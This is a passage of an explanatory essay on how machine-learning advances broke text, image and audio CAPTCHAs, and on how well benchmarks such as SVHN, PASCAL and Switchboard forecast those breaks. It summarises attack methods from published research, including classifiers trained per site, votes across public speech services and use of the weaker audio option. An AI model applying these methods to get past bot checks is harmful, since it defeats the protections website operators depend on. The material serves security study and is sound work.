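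If von Ahn meant that distorted text would keep programs out for another ten years, the right test is a 1% pass rate, which is enough for a break, rather than human accuracy. By that test, the 2011 survey had already contradicted him on thirteen of fifteen schemes, though it supported him on reCAPTCHA, the scheme he knew best. SVHN showed that recognising characters amid clutter and neighbouring characters would not be an obstacle once a program could find them. It gave no indication of when programs would be able to find them, because almost nobody was measuring that ability.

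The forecast was defensible for reCAPTCHA, but there was little evidence for it. The forecast relied on one remaining difficulty, segmentation, and on the failure of attacks that all tried to split the text into characters before reading it.

### Reading a number in one pass

Goodfellow and colleagues, who worked on Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA teams, published their system in December 2013, eighteen months after von Ahn's interview. Earlier systems located the digits, separated them and recognised each one in turn. Theirs used a single convolutional network to read the whole house number from the image.

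The network first turns the picture into a long list of numerical features. Six small classifiers then work from that same list. One estimates how many digits there are, with options from zero to five and "more than five". Each of the others estimates the digit at one position, from first to fifth. The probability of a particular number with n digits is then

P(number) = P(length is n) × P(first digit) × … × P(nth digit)

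where every probability on the right depends on the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a house numbered 175, using idealised values. The network gives a probability of 0.9 to a length of three and 0.9 to each correct digit, so the answer 175 scores 0.9^4, or about 0.66. It gives a length of four a probability of 0.09, perhaps because the edge of a door looks a little like a fourth digit. The most likely fourth digit is a 1, with a probability of 0.2, so the answer 1751 scores 0.09 × 0.9^3 × 0.2, or about 0.013. The program chooses 175.

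Training uses pictures labelled with the correct numbers and adjusts the whole network to make those numbers more probable. No step in the program marks where one digit stops and the next begins, so any separation of the digits the network needs has to develop inside it.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that the earlier layers handled segmentation and the later ones handled recognition. Accuracy on SVHN rose as they added layers, up to the eleven hidden layers of their best network, and enlarging a shallow network did not match it. Networks for single, centred objects typically had only two to four convolutional layers. The experiments support the view that depth was necessary, but they don't show which layers did the segmentation.

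The system read 96.03% of SVHN numbers correctly, where one wrong digit made the whole number wrong. A map-maker, like an attacker, can skip the hard cases, so the researchers also measured coverage, the share of pictures the system could answer at a given accuracy. At 98% accuracy, about that of human operators, it could answer 95.64% of the pictures. On a harder internal collection of tens of millions of numbers from more than twelve countries, it read 91% correctly.

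They then trained a similar network on what they described as the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text. Each picture contained one distorted word of up to eight characters, and the network had to distinguish capitals from small letters. It read 99.8% of 100,000 test pictures correctly. Two years earlier, Bursztein and colleagues had scored zero on reCAPTCHA.

The network read distorted CAPTCHA text more accurately than house numbers in photographs. One likely reason is that a program generates CAPTCHAs from a fixed set of fonts and distortions, so the training examples closely resemble the test examples, while photographs vary in uncontrolled ways. Another is that the reCAPTCHA network trained on millions of images, compared with about 200,000 numbers in SVHN. If either explanation is right, a benchmark score from natural photographs understates how well the same method can read CAPTCHAs given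 enough labelled examples.

Google could get those examples easily because it owned reCAPTCHA and knew the answers to its own distorted words. An outside attacker would have had to pay for labels, as the 2011 survey team did for its 11,000 challenges per scheme. Most attackers probably could not have matched the 99.8% accuracy immediately, but they needed only 1%. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report how few examples would have been enough to reach 1%.

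### How much warning SVHN gave

The same paper reported the first high score for reading complete house numbers and the break of reCAPTCHA's text, so the lead time measured from that score is zero. Only the results on single digits give a longer lead time, which is about two years from the release of SVHN in 2011 or twenty months from the convolutional network of April 2012.

Those longer figures overstate the warning that SVHN gave. Its single-digit task was better evidence than MNIST because it tested recognition with neighbouring digits in view, but people had already located the digits. If scores above 56% made it a full warning, MNIST would count too, and its scores had passed that level by 1998, fifteen years before reCAPTCHA's text was broken. SVHN gave a partial warning from 2011, and a reader could have learned more by asking why nobody was competing on the complete house numbers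 in the same dataset.

A reader looking for a trend in error rates on complete SVHN numbers would have found none to follow, because most of the achievable progress had come with the first system listed, in 2013. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) lists the rates, starting with 3.96% for that system. The best rate was 3.6% in 2015, and the 2018 paper's system reduced it to 3.1%.

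Goodfellow and colleagues did not think the result had been obvious either. They wrote that, before their demonstration, one could reasonably have expected depth alone not to be enough, for instance because such a deep network might be too difficult to train. They wrote this afterwards and had an interest in their result seeming surprising. Still, the 2011 survey mentions reading without segmentation only as a possibility, although the idea had been in print for about twenty years.

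Google probably had the ability before the paper was published. By publication, the system had already helped extract close to 100 million street numbers from photographs around the world. The paper gives no date for the first successful test on reCAPTCHA, so the real lead time may have been shorter than the published one, or negative.

### What Google did with its text

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that their result did not make reCAPTCHA as a whole less effective against abuse, because reCAPTCHA already combined many clues about a visitor. They accepted that distorted text on its own was now much less useful for telling people from programs. Google had an interest in reassuring websites that relied on reCAPTCHA, but its next design fits the researchers' account.

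In *Easy Does It*, Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues (2014) describe a text CAPTCHA that Google made easier. They meant it for low-risk visits, where the main purpose was to get the visitor to do something, and stated that the system did not rely on CAPTCHAs alone. People passed it 95.3% of the time on live traffic, a 6.7% improvement on the previous scheme.

Their experiments also show why Google couldn't simply crowd the letters further. More than 27,000 Mechanical Turk workers solved nearly a million challenges with different combinations of fonts, lines and spacing. Their accuracy stayed in the usual range of 90 to 95% when neighbouring letters just touched, but fell sharply when letters overlapped at all. Lengthening the challenges reduced human accuracy less, by about 1.5 percentage points for each extra character, but extra characters add little protection against a program that reads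 each one correctly more than 99.9% of the time. A network as accurate as Google's would still pass more than 99% of challenges twice as long (0.998^2).

In 2014 Bursztein and others published a solver meant for text CAPTCHAs in general instead of one scheme at a time. Bursztein and colleagues now warn on the web page for the 2011 survey that such generalised methods have made its attack techniques and design guidelines obsolete. Those guidelines, which included crowding the letters and varying their number, had lasted about three years.

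### A claim without a paper

In October 2013, some weeks before Google announced in the Goodfellow paper that software could solve reCAPTCHA's text, the Californian start-up Vicarious (2013) announced that its own software could reliably solve modern CAPTCHAs, including those of Google, Yahoo and PayPal. It claimed success rates of up to 90%, cited the 1% threshold and said that text CAPTCHAs no longer worked for telling humans from machines.

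Outsiders had little to check beyond a demonstration. The company had not submitted a paper to a journal, Newsday reported, and it refused to give further technical details, according to The Independent. A chart in The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013) gave accuracy per character, which left it unclear whether the headline figure of 90% referred to single characters or whole challenges. Even if it referred to single characters, the program would still have passed about 43% of eight-character challenges.

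Von Ahn was unimpressed. He had received as many as 50 claims to have beaten CAPTCHAs over the previous decade, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, and he told reporters that such stories had appeared every six months since 2003. This history was a fair reason to ignore another press release, but it did not show that distorted text was safe, because several of the earlier claims were correct, including the breaks of EZ-Gimpy and of Microsoft's scheme. Designers had kept distorted text in use after those breaks by changing the distortions.

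He also did not say that the claim was false. He told Popular Science that the accuracy was a little on the higher end for programs of this kind, and that the next step would be to ask people to identify objects in photographs. He was describing a replacement for distorted text sixteen months after the ten-year forecast.

Vicarious published its method in *Science* on 26 October 2017, four years after the announcement. Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017) gives the method's success rate on reCAPTCHA as 66.6%, compared with 87.4% for people, and reports rates above 50% on various text CAPTCHAs. The model needed much less training data than other leading systems and was less affected by small changes in character spacing. That made it more relevant to outside attackers than Google's network, which had learned from millions of examples.

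If the 2013 software could do what Vicarious claimed, the evidence came four years after the announcement. The 2017 model may have been a later and better system, in which case the lag was shorter. Vicarious did not publish proof until 2017, but within about two months of the company's press release, Google's paper had already shown that software could break distorted-text CAPTCHAs. Dating the break by the *Science* paper alone would therefore credit SVHN with about six years of warning instead of two at most.

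The 2017 figures also seem to support von Ahn, since people still outperformed the program five years into his ten-year period. But Google's network had scored far higher in 2013, and human performance on reCAPTCHA is uncertain. An earlier study that Bursztein and colleagues cite in their survey put it at 72 to 75%, well below von Ahn's 92%. Google had replaced distorted text as its main test in December 2014, nearly three years before the Vicarious researchers advised websites to adopt stronger ways of blocking bots.

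## Object-recognition contests and Microsoft's cats-and-dogs test

In 2013 von Ahn said that tests would next ask people to identify objects in photographs, but Microsoft had launched such a test in 2007. Visitors to a site using Asirra, short for Animal Species Image Recognition for Restricting Access, saw twelve photographs of cats and dogs and had to select all the cats. A Microsoft blog post described it on 17 May 2007, and its designers presented it at a security conference that autumn. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) reported in *Asirra* that people passed 99.6% of challenges and took less than 30 seconds over each. They estimated that a computer would have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing unless machine vision improved dramatically.

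Asirra had a forerunner called KittenAuth, which showed nine pictures of animals, three of them cats. Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda point out that KittenAuth's collection held fewer than 100 pictures, so an attacker could label them all by hand. Asirra drew on more than three million photographs from Petfinder.com, a website that finds homes for stray animals, which staff at thousands of animal shelters had already labelled as cats or dogs. In return, Microsoft put an "adopt me" link under each photograph. Clicking the link cancelled the challenge, so an attacker could not look up the animal's species on Petfinder and then answer.

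The designers also wrote a forecast of how accurate programs would become, based partly on a public benchmark, and few CAPTCHAs have a comparable forecast.

### A forecast of 60%

Elson and colleagues argued that general machine vision was a much harder problem than reading text. For cats and dogs, they cited the 2006 round of the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, an annual contest in which programs had to identify the kinds of object in a photograph. According to Golle's summary in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* (2008), the results suggested that the two animals were especially hard for programs to tell apart.

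They also built a classifier that used only the mix of colours in each picture. It was right on 56.9% of photographs, where guessing would score 50%. After reviewing the research literature and consulting vision experts at Microsoft Research, they concluded that accuracy above 60% "will be difficult without a significant advance in the state of the art". *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* (2009) quotes the passage in full. Six years after they reached that conclusion, the organisers of a public contest on the same photographs described the consultation more modestly, as "an informal poll", in an account reproduced in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Cats Vs. Dogs*.

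To pass 1% of twelve-photograph challenges, a program must classify each photograph correctly about 68% of the time. The designers may have wanted a stricter limit, since Hossen and Hei's *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* gives the designers' tolerance as 0.6%, which corresponds to 65% accuracy. Asirra was therefore safe only if programs' actual accuracy exceeded the forecast by no more than five to eight percentage points.

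The PASCAL results could not support a forecast that precise. They showed that cats and dogs were harder to separate than, say, cats and bicycles, but not how often a program would be right when choosing only between cats and dogs, with thousands of examples of each to learn from. The 60% figure came from the experts, and nobody attached a margin of error to it.

### From 1 in 459 to 1 in 54,000

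A program that classifies 60% of photographs correctly passes a twelve-photograph challenge about once in 459 attempts (0.6^12). The designers' headline figure of 1 in 54,000 is more than a hundred times smaller. It can't be the chance of passing a single challenge, because it is also smaller than the 1 in 4,096 chance of passing by tossing a coin for each photograph.

The likely explanation is a rule about repeated attempts that Douceur, Elson and Howell (2009) describe in a patent application, *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets*. The website keeps a token count for each visitor or network address. Once the tokens run out, the site treats the next correct answer as wrong but adds a few tokens, and the visitor has to answer correctly again before those run out. People usually answer correctly, so they hardly notice the rule, but a program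 that succeeds once in 459 attempts will almost always use up the new tokens before it succeeds again.

If the visitor gets four tries for the second correct answer, the chance is roughly 4 × (1/459)^2, or 1 in 53,000. That is close enough to the published figure that this explanation is probably right, although four is a guess chosen to fit the figure.

On this reading, the 60% forecast accounts for the 1 in 459, and the retry rule accounts for the remaining factor of more than a hundred. A distorted-text test could have used the same rule. Without the rule, random guessing would have passed the cats-and-dogs test more often than the 1 in 10,000 that Chellapilla and Simard would tolerate, and the designers' colour classifier would have passed about once in 870 attempts.

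### Colour, texture and 13,000 photographs

On 24 March 2008, less than five months after the conference, Philippe Golle, a researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center, posted an attack on Asirra. Golle's program classified 82.7% of Asirra's photographs correctly, enough to pass 10.3% of challenges. That is well above any bot success rate tolerated in practice, and about 47 times the rate the forecast implied.

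The program used support-vector machines, a standard method that finds the boundary that best separates labelled examples of two classes. It described each photograph by its colours and textures (the fine patterns that fur, grass or carpet make). It had no general ability to recognise objects. Golle collected 13,000 photographs from Asirra's website and labelled them, and his best result came from training on 8,000 and testing on 2,000.

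Those 13,000 photographs were less than half of 1% of Asirra's collection. With millions of pictures, the collection was too large for an attacker to look up the answers, as one could with KittenAuth, but a program could still learn from a sample and apply what it learned to the rest.

Another abstract of the paper, on the website of the research institute SRI, gives lower figures for a single support-vector machine, which classified 80.6% of photographs correctly and solved 7.5% of challenges. Combining several such classifiers evidently added about two percentage points of accuracy, which raised the pass rate by more than a third.

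Golle's pass rate matches 0.827^12 to within rounding, so it was probably calculated rather than counted from challenges passed. That matters less for Asirra than it would for distorted text, where errors cluster. Asirra drew its photographs more or less at random, so a difficult one did not make the next more likely to be difficult, and the simple product should be nearly exact.

The forecast had allowed for a significant advance in the state of the art, but Golle's attack was hardly one. Golle cites the 1995 paper on support-vector machines, a 1999 comparison of texture features and a 2001 software library for training the classifiers. The designers had access to all of these in 2007. The forecast failed because nobody they consulted had tried existing methods hard enough on this task.

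### Why the contest was a poor guide

PASCAL's organisers did not set out to measure how well programs separate cats from dogs. *Cats and Dogs* (Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2012) points out that most of the categories in such contests look quite different from one another. Competitors therefore had little reason to put special effort into one similar pair. An attacker has a strong reason to work on that pair and can ignore all other objects. Choosing between two known answers is also far easier than deciding what, if anything, a photograph contains.

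An experiment by Parkhi and colleagues suggests that a program can tell cats from dogs without first recognising an animal, a step the designers may also have assumed was necessary. The researchers collected photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog, mostly from pet-lovers' websites and the photo-sharing site Flickr. One of their programs, trained on about 3,700 photographs, cut each picture into small patches, matched every patch to the nearest of 4,000 typical ones and counted the matches. Without locating the animal, it separated cats from dogs 82.6% of the time, almost exactly Golle's figure.

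That similarity weakens one possible excuse for the forecast, that something peculiar to Petfinder's photographs gave the answers away. A different collection, assembled by other people, had about as much usable information in its patterns of fur and background. The match could be partly coincidence, since the programs and the photographs both differed, but in both cases a few thousand labelled pictures and a method that did not model an animal's shape were enough.

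Elson and colleagues had tried a statistical shortcut themselves, and its 56.9% accuracy must have looked like reassuring evidence that such shortcuts failed. The gap between their classifier and Golle's reflects a difference in effort. Gimpy's designers had made a similar mistake with commercial text-recognition software. Both teams ran a quick attack of their own and took its failure as a sign of what a determined attacker would achieve.

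It is debatable whether the break should be attributed to a design flaw or to progress in AI. Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda also list side-channel attacks on Asirra, which use information other than what the picture shows and clearly exploit the design. Golle's program, however, analyzed the pictures and solved the same task used in Asirra, on photographs it had not seen before. By the definition von Ahn and colleagues gave in 2003, that is a solution to the stated problem, even if it contributed little to computer vision.

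No public benchmark measured the component task, which made the break hard to predict. The first published score above the needed 68% was Golle's own, in the paper that announced the break, so there was no lead time. The PASCAL results also did some harm by encouraging Microsoft's designers to trust a test that existing methods could already beat, whereas MNIST scores could only have misled a defender into replacing crowded text too early.

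### Safeguards

Golle did not conclude that websites should abandon Asirra. In the preprint, Golle wrote that Asirra, with appropriate safeguards, offered "an appealing balance between usability and security". In the later abstract, Golle is more cautious about using Asirra without safeguards and assesses both of the designers' rules for repeated attempts.

One was the token rule, which Golle found reduced the damage. Assuming four tries, a program as accurate as his would still get in about once every 38 attempts, or 2.6% of the time, down from 10.3%. The rule had apparently accounted for most of the 1 in 54,000 figure, but it was much weaker against a program that passed one challenge in ten.

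Microsoft's *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit* describes the other rule, which was meant to help people who made an occasional mistake. A visitor who got part of a challenge wrong earned partial credit, and a similar near miss on a later challenge could then count as a pass. Golle found that this weakened Asirra considerably and advised against it. The rule also helped programs, because one with 82.7% accuracy makes at most one mistake on about 36% of challenges. At the forecast 60%, it would have done so on only 2%, and the rule would have added little risk.

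### Faces, and then neural networks

By 2012, programs could beat Asirra by recognising the animals. Parkhi and colleagues built one template for cats' faces and one for dogs'. Each template had an outline of the whole face joined to eight smaller parts, which could shift a little to fit an individual animal. The program scored how well each template matched a photograph, and a simple classifier used the two scores to choose between cat and dog.

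They trained the program on their own collection and tested it on 24,990 photographs that Microsoft had released for research. It classified 92.9% of them correctly, which by their calculation gives a 42% chance of passing a challenge. (They credit Golle's program with a 9.2% chance, but its 82.7% accuracy gives 10.2%.) Unlike Golle, they used none of Asirra's photographs for training, so an attacker no longer needed labelled examples from the test's own source.

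The PASCAL contest would still have made the task look hard. In its 2011 round, the same kind of template, applied to whole bodies, achieved an average precision of 31.7% on cats and 22.1% on dogs, against 54% on bicycles. Average precision is high when a program locates most of the objects and ranks few false detections above the real ones. It can't be compared directly with accuracy on a choice between two answers, where guessing scores 50%. The template did badly on cats and dogs because their bodies bend into many shapes. Their faces stay much the same, though, and Asirra didn't require a program to find the body.

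Anyone who judged Asirra by those PASCAL scores would have thought it secure at about the time that a program could pass it on two attempts out of five. PASCAL measured real progress, and its scores were low because the problem it posed was still hard, but a program could pass Asirra without solving that problem.

On 25 September 2013, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, released a set of Asirra's photographs for a competition, which made them a public benchmark. The prize was a small donation to an animal charity. *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* (Lopez, 2013) reported that within about two weeks the leading entry had scored 96.7% and the next best 85.7%. The gap raised questions about the leader's methods, and one forum member complained that the contest would become an exercise in catching cheats.

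The final result suggests that legitimate methods could reach such a score. The contest was due to end on 1 February 2014. Pierre Sermanet, a co-author of the 2012 paper on house-number digits, won it with 98.9% accuracy, which is enough for a program to pass about 88% of Asirra challenges. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* reports that he used OverFeat, a deep-learning library he had written during his doctorate. The second-placed entry apparently also used a convolutional network. Sermanet had recently won part of the contest based on ImageNet, a far larger collection of labelled photographs.

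The table lists these results with the number of photographs a challenge would have needed to keep each program to a 1% pass rate. The last column assumes that a person takes 2.5 seconds per photograph, based on the designers' limit of 30 seconds for twelve photographs.

| Date | Source | Accuracy per photograph | Challenges passed | Photographs needed for a 1% limit | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
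| 2007 | Elson and colleagues, colour classifier | 56.9% | 0.1% | 9 | 23 seconds |
| 2007 | Elson and colleagues, forecast | 60% | 0.2% | 10 | 25 seconds |
| March 2008 | Golle | 82.7% | 10.3% | 25 | 1 minute |
| 2012 | Parkhi and colleagues | 92.9% | 42% | 63 | 2.6 minutes |
| Early 2014 | Sermanet, reported by KDnuggets | 98.9% | 88% | 417 | 17 minutes |

In 2008 Microsoft could have restored the 1% limit by roughly doubling the length of the test, though this would have tried visitors' patience. By 2012 the test would have had to be longer than most visitors would accept, and by 2014 absurdly long. A defender who had tracked accuracy on Asirra's own photographs after Golle's attack would have had several years to prepare a replacement. But only two such results, four years apart, were published before the Kaggle contest, and the first had already broken the test.

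Asirra stayed in use long after that break. In April 2012, Bott (2012) recommended it in *finally a captcha that works for humans* as a relief from distorted text, after encountering a Ticketmaster challenge he could barely read. Parkhi and colleagues wrote the same year that a number of websites were using it to keep out bots. Those sites may have attracted too few attackers to make writing an attack program worthwhile, or the token rule may have been enough protection. Microsoft eventually closed the service, but neither the date nor an official reason is well documented, so the closure can't be attributed to any of these attacks.

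## Speech recognition and audio CAPTCHAs

Many blind people browse with a screen reader, software that speaks a page's text aloud, but it cannot interpret a CAPTCHA's pictures of distorted words or cats. Websites therefore offered an audio challenge alongside the picture. Visitors listened to a recording of letters or digits spoken over background noise and typed what they heard. Google's later versions used short phrases.

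Tam, Hyde and colleagues wrote in *Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs* (2008) that nobody had formally tested the security of audio CAPTCHAs, although popular websites already relied on them. Speech researchers had been measuring performance on the component task, naming a spoken digit, for years.

### Digits and conversations

Researchers score a speech recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with what the speaker said, count the words it replaced (S), dropped (D) and added (I), and divide the total by the number of words spoken (N):

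word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "seven three two" and the program writes "seven tree two two", it has replaced one word and added another, so its word error rate is 67%. If the program adds no words, its word error rate is one minus its accuracy on each word. A program therefore solves 1% of eight-digit challenges, enough to count as a break, once its word error rate falls to about 44%.

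The closest benchmark was TIDIGITS, a collection of digit strings that Texas Instruments recorded from more than 300 speakers in quiet conditions in the early 1980s. By the early 1990s the best systems got well under 1% of the digits wrong. In 2000 researchers released Aurora-2, which added the noise of trains, cars, streets and crowds to those recordings. Within a few years, systems trained on similar noise got roughly one digit in ten wrong on average, though many more when the noise was loudest. A program that got one digit in ten wrong would pass about 43% of eight-digit challenges.

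Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers, was much better known. In October 2016 Microsoft researchers reported a word error rate of 5.9% on it, about the same as professional transcribers, and claimed human parity. By then, attacks on audio CAPTCHAs had been in print for eight years. Telephone conversations are harder to recognise than digit challenges because speakers mumble, interrupt each other and use any words they like, while a digit challenge has a vocabulary of ten.

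Human parity was also too high a threshold for predicting a break. In 2008 the best systems still got well over one word in ten wrong on Switchboard. That was poor by human standards but far better than the 44% an attacker needed on an easier task.

### Classifiers built for one website

Luis von Ahn, one of reCAPTCHA's creators, was among Tam's co-authors and so helped to break its audio CAPTCHA. The team collected 1,000 recordings each from Google, the news site Digg and an older version of reCAPTCHA, and used 900 from each source for training and 100 for testing. Their program cut out a short stretch of sound around each of the loudest moments and classified it as a digit, a letter or noise. The best classifiers were support-vector machines, the method Golle used against Asirra.

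The program answered 71% of Digg's challenges exactly right, 67% of Google's and 45% of reCAPTCHA's. Because reCAPTCHA accepted answers with one mistake, the program's actual pass rate there was 58%. With only 100 test recordings, these figures could be off by about ten percentage points, but Tam and colleagues considered a 5% pass rate enough for a break. They put the human pass rate on reCAPTCHA's audio at only 70%, so designers had little room to make it harder, though the 70% may be for a newer version.

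Digg had the largest vocabulary of the three but was the easiest to break, because its noise sounded like static or running water and the spoken characters were easy to find against it. Google and reCAPTCHA played human voices backwards behind the digits. As with distorted text, much of the protection came from the difficulty of segmentation. Solving 45% of eight-digit challenges exactly implies about 90% accuracy on each digit, which is close to the Aurora-2 results of several years earlier.

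Even when speech recognisers had low error rates on digits, an attacker could not necessarily download one and use it to break a CAPTCHA. In *Decaptcha* (2009), Bursztein and Bethard tried Sphinx, a leading open-source recogniser, on eBay's six-digit challenges. It passed 0.3% of them with a model tuned to TIDIGITS and 1.0% with a model for general speech. The general model probably did better because it had learned from a wider range of noise and pronunciation. A classifier they trained on eBay's own recordings passed 75.1%.

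A defender who had tested eBay's audio CAPTCHA with the available software would have measured a success rate right at the 1% limit, even though a purpose-built program could already pass three out of four challenges. The eBay attack also benefited from a design flaw that let visitors download the same challenge repeatedly with different voices and noise, so one label covered many training examples.

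### Noise that troubled people more

*The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas* (Bursztein, Beauxis and colleagues, 2011) extended the method to six schemes. The table compares their program's success rate with the rate expected from its per-character accuracy if errors were independent.

| Scheme | Characters | Background sound | Accuracy per character | Expected pass rate | Actual pass rate |
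|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize | 5 | Almost none | 97.1% | 86% | 89.2% |
| eBay | 6 | Varied noise and speech | 92.5% | 63% | 82.9% |
| Microsoft | 10 | Several conversations | 89.6% | 33% | 49.0% |
| Yahoo | 7 | Children's voices | 74.7% | 13% | 45.5% |
| Digg | 5 | White noise | 76.6% | 26% | 41.0% |
| reCAPTCHA | 8 | Conversations and digit-like voices | 40.5% | 0.07% | 1.5% |

These rates cover only the challenges that the program attempted. It attempted nearly all of them except at eBay (86%) and Microsoft (81%). The researchers described the eBay result as an improvement on the 2009 rate of 75%, but the 2009 rate covered every challenge. The new rate is about 71% when counted the same way.

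The program always solved more challenges than independent errors would predict, and more than three times as many on Yahoo's. Errors were concentrated in a few challenges because some recordings were noisier than others, and because missing the first digit put every later digit in the wrong position, so they all counted as errors. The other challenges had no errors. A defender who applied the needed-accuracy formula to Yahoo's audio would have considerably overestimated its security.

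The reCAPTCHA result is weaker evidence because the test set had only 200 recordings, so a pass rate of 1.5% means about three successes. Bursztein and his co-authors asked for test sets of 1,000 in their survey of text schemes. Semantic noise protected reCAPTCHA. This is sound, such as speech or music, that resembles the digits and differs from them only in meaning. The program could not separate the digits from the other voices by loudness.

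Designers had a reason for choosing noisy digits. Almost ten years earlier, Kochanski and others had built a synthetic benchmark for audio CAPTCHAs by adding noise to spoken digits, and concluded that people outperformed speech recognition systems. According to Bursztein and colleagues, that study guided the design of later audio CAPTCHAs. They used the same method to generate 4.2 million challenges with nine kinds of noise. On repetitive noise such as echoes and crackling, their program was right on more than 80% of the challenges it attempted, even when the noise was louder than the speech. The exception was short bursts of static, on which it was right 64% of the time in the worst case. They suspected that computers might cope with repetitive noise better than people do.

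The two studies probably reached opposite verdicts because the earlier one judged machines by speech recognition systems, while the 2011 program had been trained on the specific noise it would face. Designers had consulted a benchmark that closely matched their test, but it did not measure what an attacker could achieve with a few hundred labelled examples.

People struggled with the same recordings. Bursztein and colleagues paid workers to label 10,000 new challenges from each of Microsoft, Yahoo and reCAPTCHA, and accepted a label only when three workers agreed, which happened for about 10% of the challenges. The researchers left out Google's audio because it was too hard for people to label reliably.

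### Speech recognition for hire

In 2012 a group at the hacker conference Defcon used its own large neural network to pass more than 99% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges. Google changed the test twice, and the group still passed about 60% each time. *unCaptcha* (Bock, Patel and Hughey, 2017) recounts this history and notes that the group needed gigabytes of training data. Another attack using a specially trained model passed 52% of the 2013 version, according to the survey *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021).

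By 2017 attackers could use online services for speech recognition, the hardest part of breaking an audio CAPTCHA. Google, Microsoft, IBM and others offered these services for transcribing ordinary speech, with free allowances. Bock and his co-authors at the University of Maryland sent spoken digits from reCAPTCHA to six free services, corrected the results when a service returned a word that sounded like a digit, and combined the answers by a weighted vote. This method passed 85.15% of 459 ten-digit challenges in an average of 5.4 seconds, while the recordings lasted 19 seconds.

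If a 1% pass rate counts as a break, general speech recognition was already good enough. Microsoft's service alone would have passed 10.4% of the challenges, the most of any single service, and Google Cloud's would have passed 2.6%. Bock and colleagues were aiming for at least 50%, because they assumed an attacker with one computer and one network address. The services' pass rates match the formula for challenges that allow one mistake. Under that rule, a program needs only about 50% accuracy on each of ten digits to pass 1% of challenges. Google Cloud's service reached 55.6% accuracy before any correction for words that sounded alike. Sphinx, the state-of-the-art program of 2009, had the lowest accuracy of the six, at 6.6%.

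In the same year, Solanki and others used off-the-shelf speech services to mount a low-cost attack on several popular audio schemes (*An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, 2021). *In Deep Trouble* (2018), by their co-author Polakis, describes the results as effective generic solvers. In 2008 and 2011, researchers had had to collect recordings from each website and train a separate classifier for it. With the new services, an attacker no longer needed to know how speech recognition worked, and a change of voices or noise no longer made the attacker's training data obsolete.

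The 2017 breaks may not have depended on the advances that Microsoft had announced on Switchboard the year before. Bock and colleagues built a second solver that used no online service. It compared each digit with labelled samples, using a description of sound standardised for mobile phones in 2003. With 250 labelled challenges, which one person could prepare in under an hour and a half, it passed 51%. Digit challenges were therefore still vulnerable to old methods, and the general services mainly made the attack more accurate and saved the attacker some work.

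### The weakest way in

In 2017, a visitor to a site using reCAPTCHA could press a headphone icon to replace the grid of pictures with an audio challenge, and passing the audio was enough to pass the whole test. An attacker could also choose between them, so a program's best pass rate was the higher of its rates on the picture and audio challenges. Such a system fails as soon as either type of challenge does, so adding another type can make it fail sooner but not later.

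Someone who followed only image benchmarks could therefore have correctly predicted when distorted text would be broken, yet predicted too late that the system websites used would fail. In 2011 Bursztein and his co-authors called Google's text scheme unbroken after more than four years, but Tam and colleagues had passed 67% of Google's audio challenges in 2008. In June 2012 von Ahn predicted that people would stay ahead of computers for another ten years, but the Defcon group passed reCAPTCHA's audio challenges that same year, at least a year before Google's own network read the text.

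Websites could defend against this by limiting attempts, and reCAPTCHA also examined the visitor's browser and history before deciding how hard a challenge to give. Bock and colleagues nevertheless created accounts on the discussion site Reddit with reCAPTCHA on its highest security setting, and met no limit on requests for new challenges. Removing the audio option would have prevented the attack but also locked out blind visitors, and stricter checks on audio users mostly affect blind people too.

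### From digits to phrases

Providers usually responded by making the recordings harder. After the 2008 study, reCAPTCHA added distortion and extended its vocabulary to the numbers from 0 to 99. *Gmail Audio CAPTCHA Broken* (2008), a mailing-list post, reports an impression that Google had turned up the noise on its sign-up page and calls the result "pretty annoying". After a researcher showed in 2016 that Google's speech service could solve reCAPTCHA's four- or five-digit challenges, Google lengthened them to ten digits and added noise.

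Bock and colleagues told Google about their attack in March 2017 and recommended a larger vocabulary. Tam and colleagues had proposed using whole phrases in 2008, because people can use context to fill in words they hear badly. Bock and colleagues doubted that this would work for long, since speech recognisers could also use context by then.

Google replaced the digits with phrases, which initially stopped the attack. By June 2018 the Maryland researchers had beaten the new version with a single request to one public speech service. Their success rate rose to around 90%, according to the university's *unCaptcha* web page. Speech services handled phrases better because they were built for ordinary speech and had often mistaken isolated digits for other words. Although Switchboard had been a poor guide to digit challenges, it was a good guide to this change, because Google moved its test towards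 ordinary speech after Microsoft had already claimed human parity on that kind of speech.

In January 2021, The Hacker News (2021) reported that the researcher Nikolai Tschacher was still solving reCAPTCHA's audio challenges with Google's own speech service, with 97% accuracy. Jain, Tripathi and colleagues (2019) described existing audio CAPTCHAs, which were meant to help visually impaired people, as both hard to use and insecure against speech recognition. They tested four audio schemes with 60 sighted and 19 visually impaired people.

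Some researchers have tried to exploit the remaining differences between human and machine hearing. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) describes recordings altered so that people can understand them but speech recognisers mistranscribe them. It reports that machine success stayed below 1%, even when the attacker knew exactly how the recordings were made.

Deployed audio challenges remain much weaker. *Aura-CAPTCHA* (2025) cites evaluations in which the "tiny" version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, reached 97% accuracy on digit challenges, and commercial services reached 99% for less than a cent per challenge. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, January 2026) tested seven widely deployed audio CAPTCHAs against speech recognisers and audio-language models, which take in sound and answer questions about it in text. The programs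 solved most of the seven at high rates. The paper proposed a replacement built on audio illusions, which exploit quirks of human hearing.

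## ImageNet, object detection and Google's picture grids

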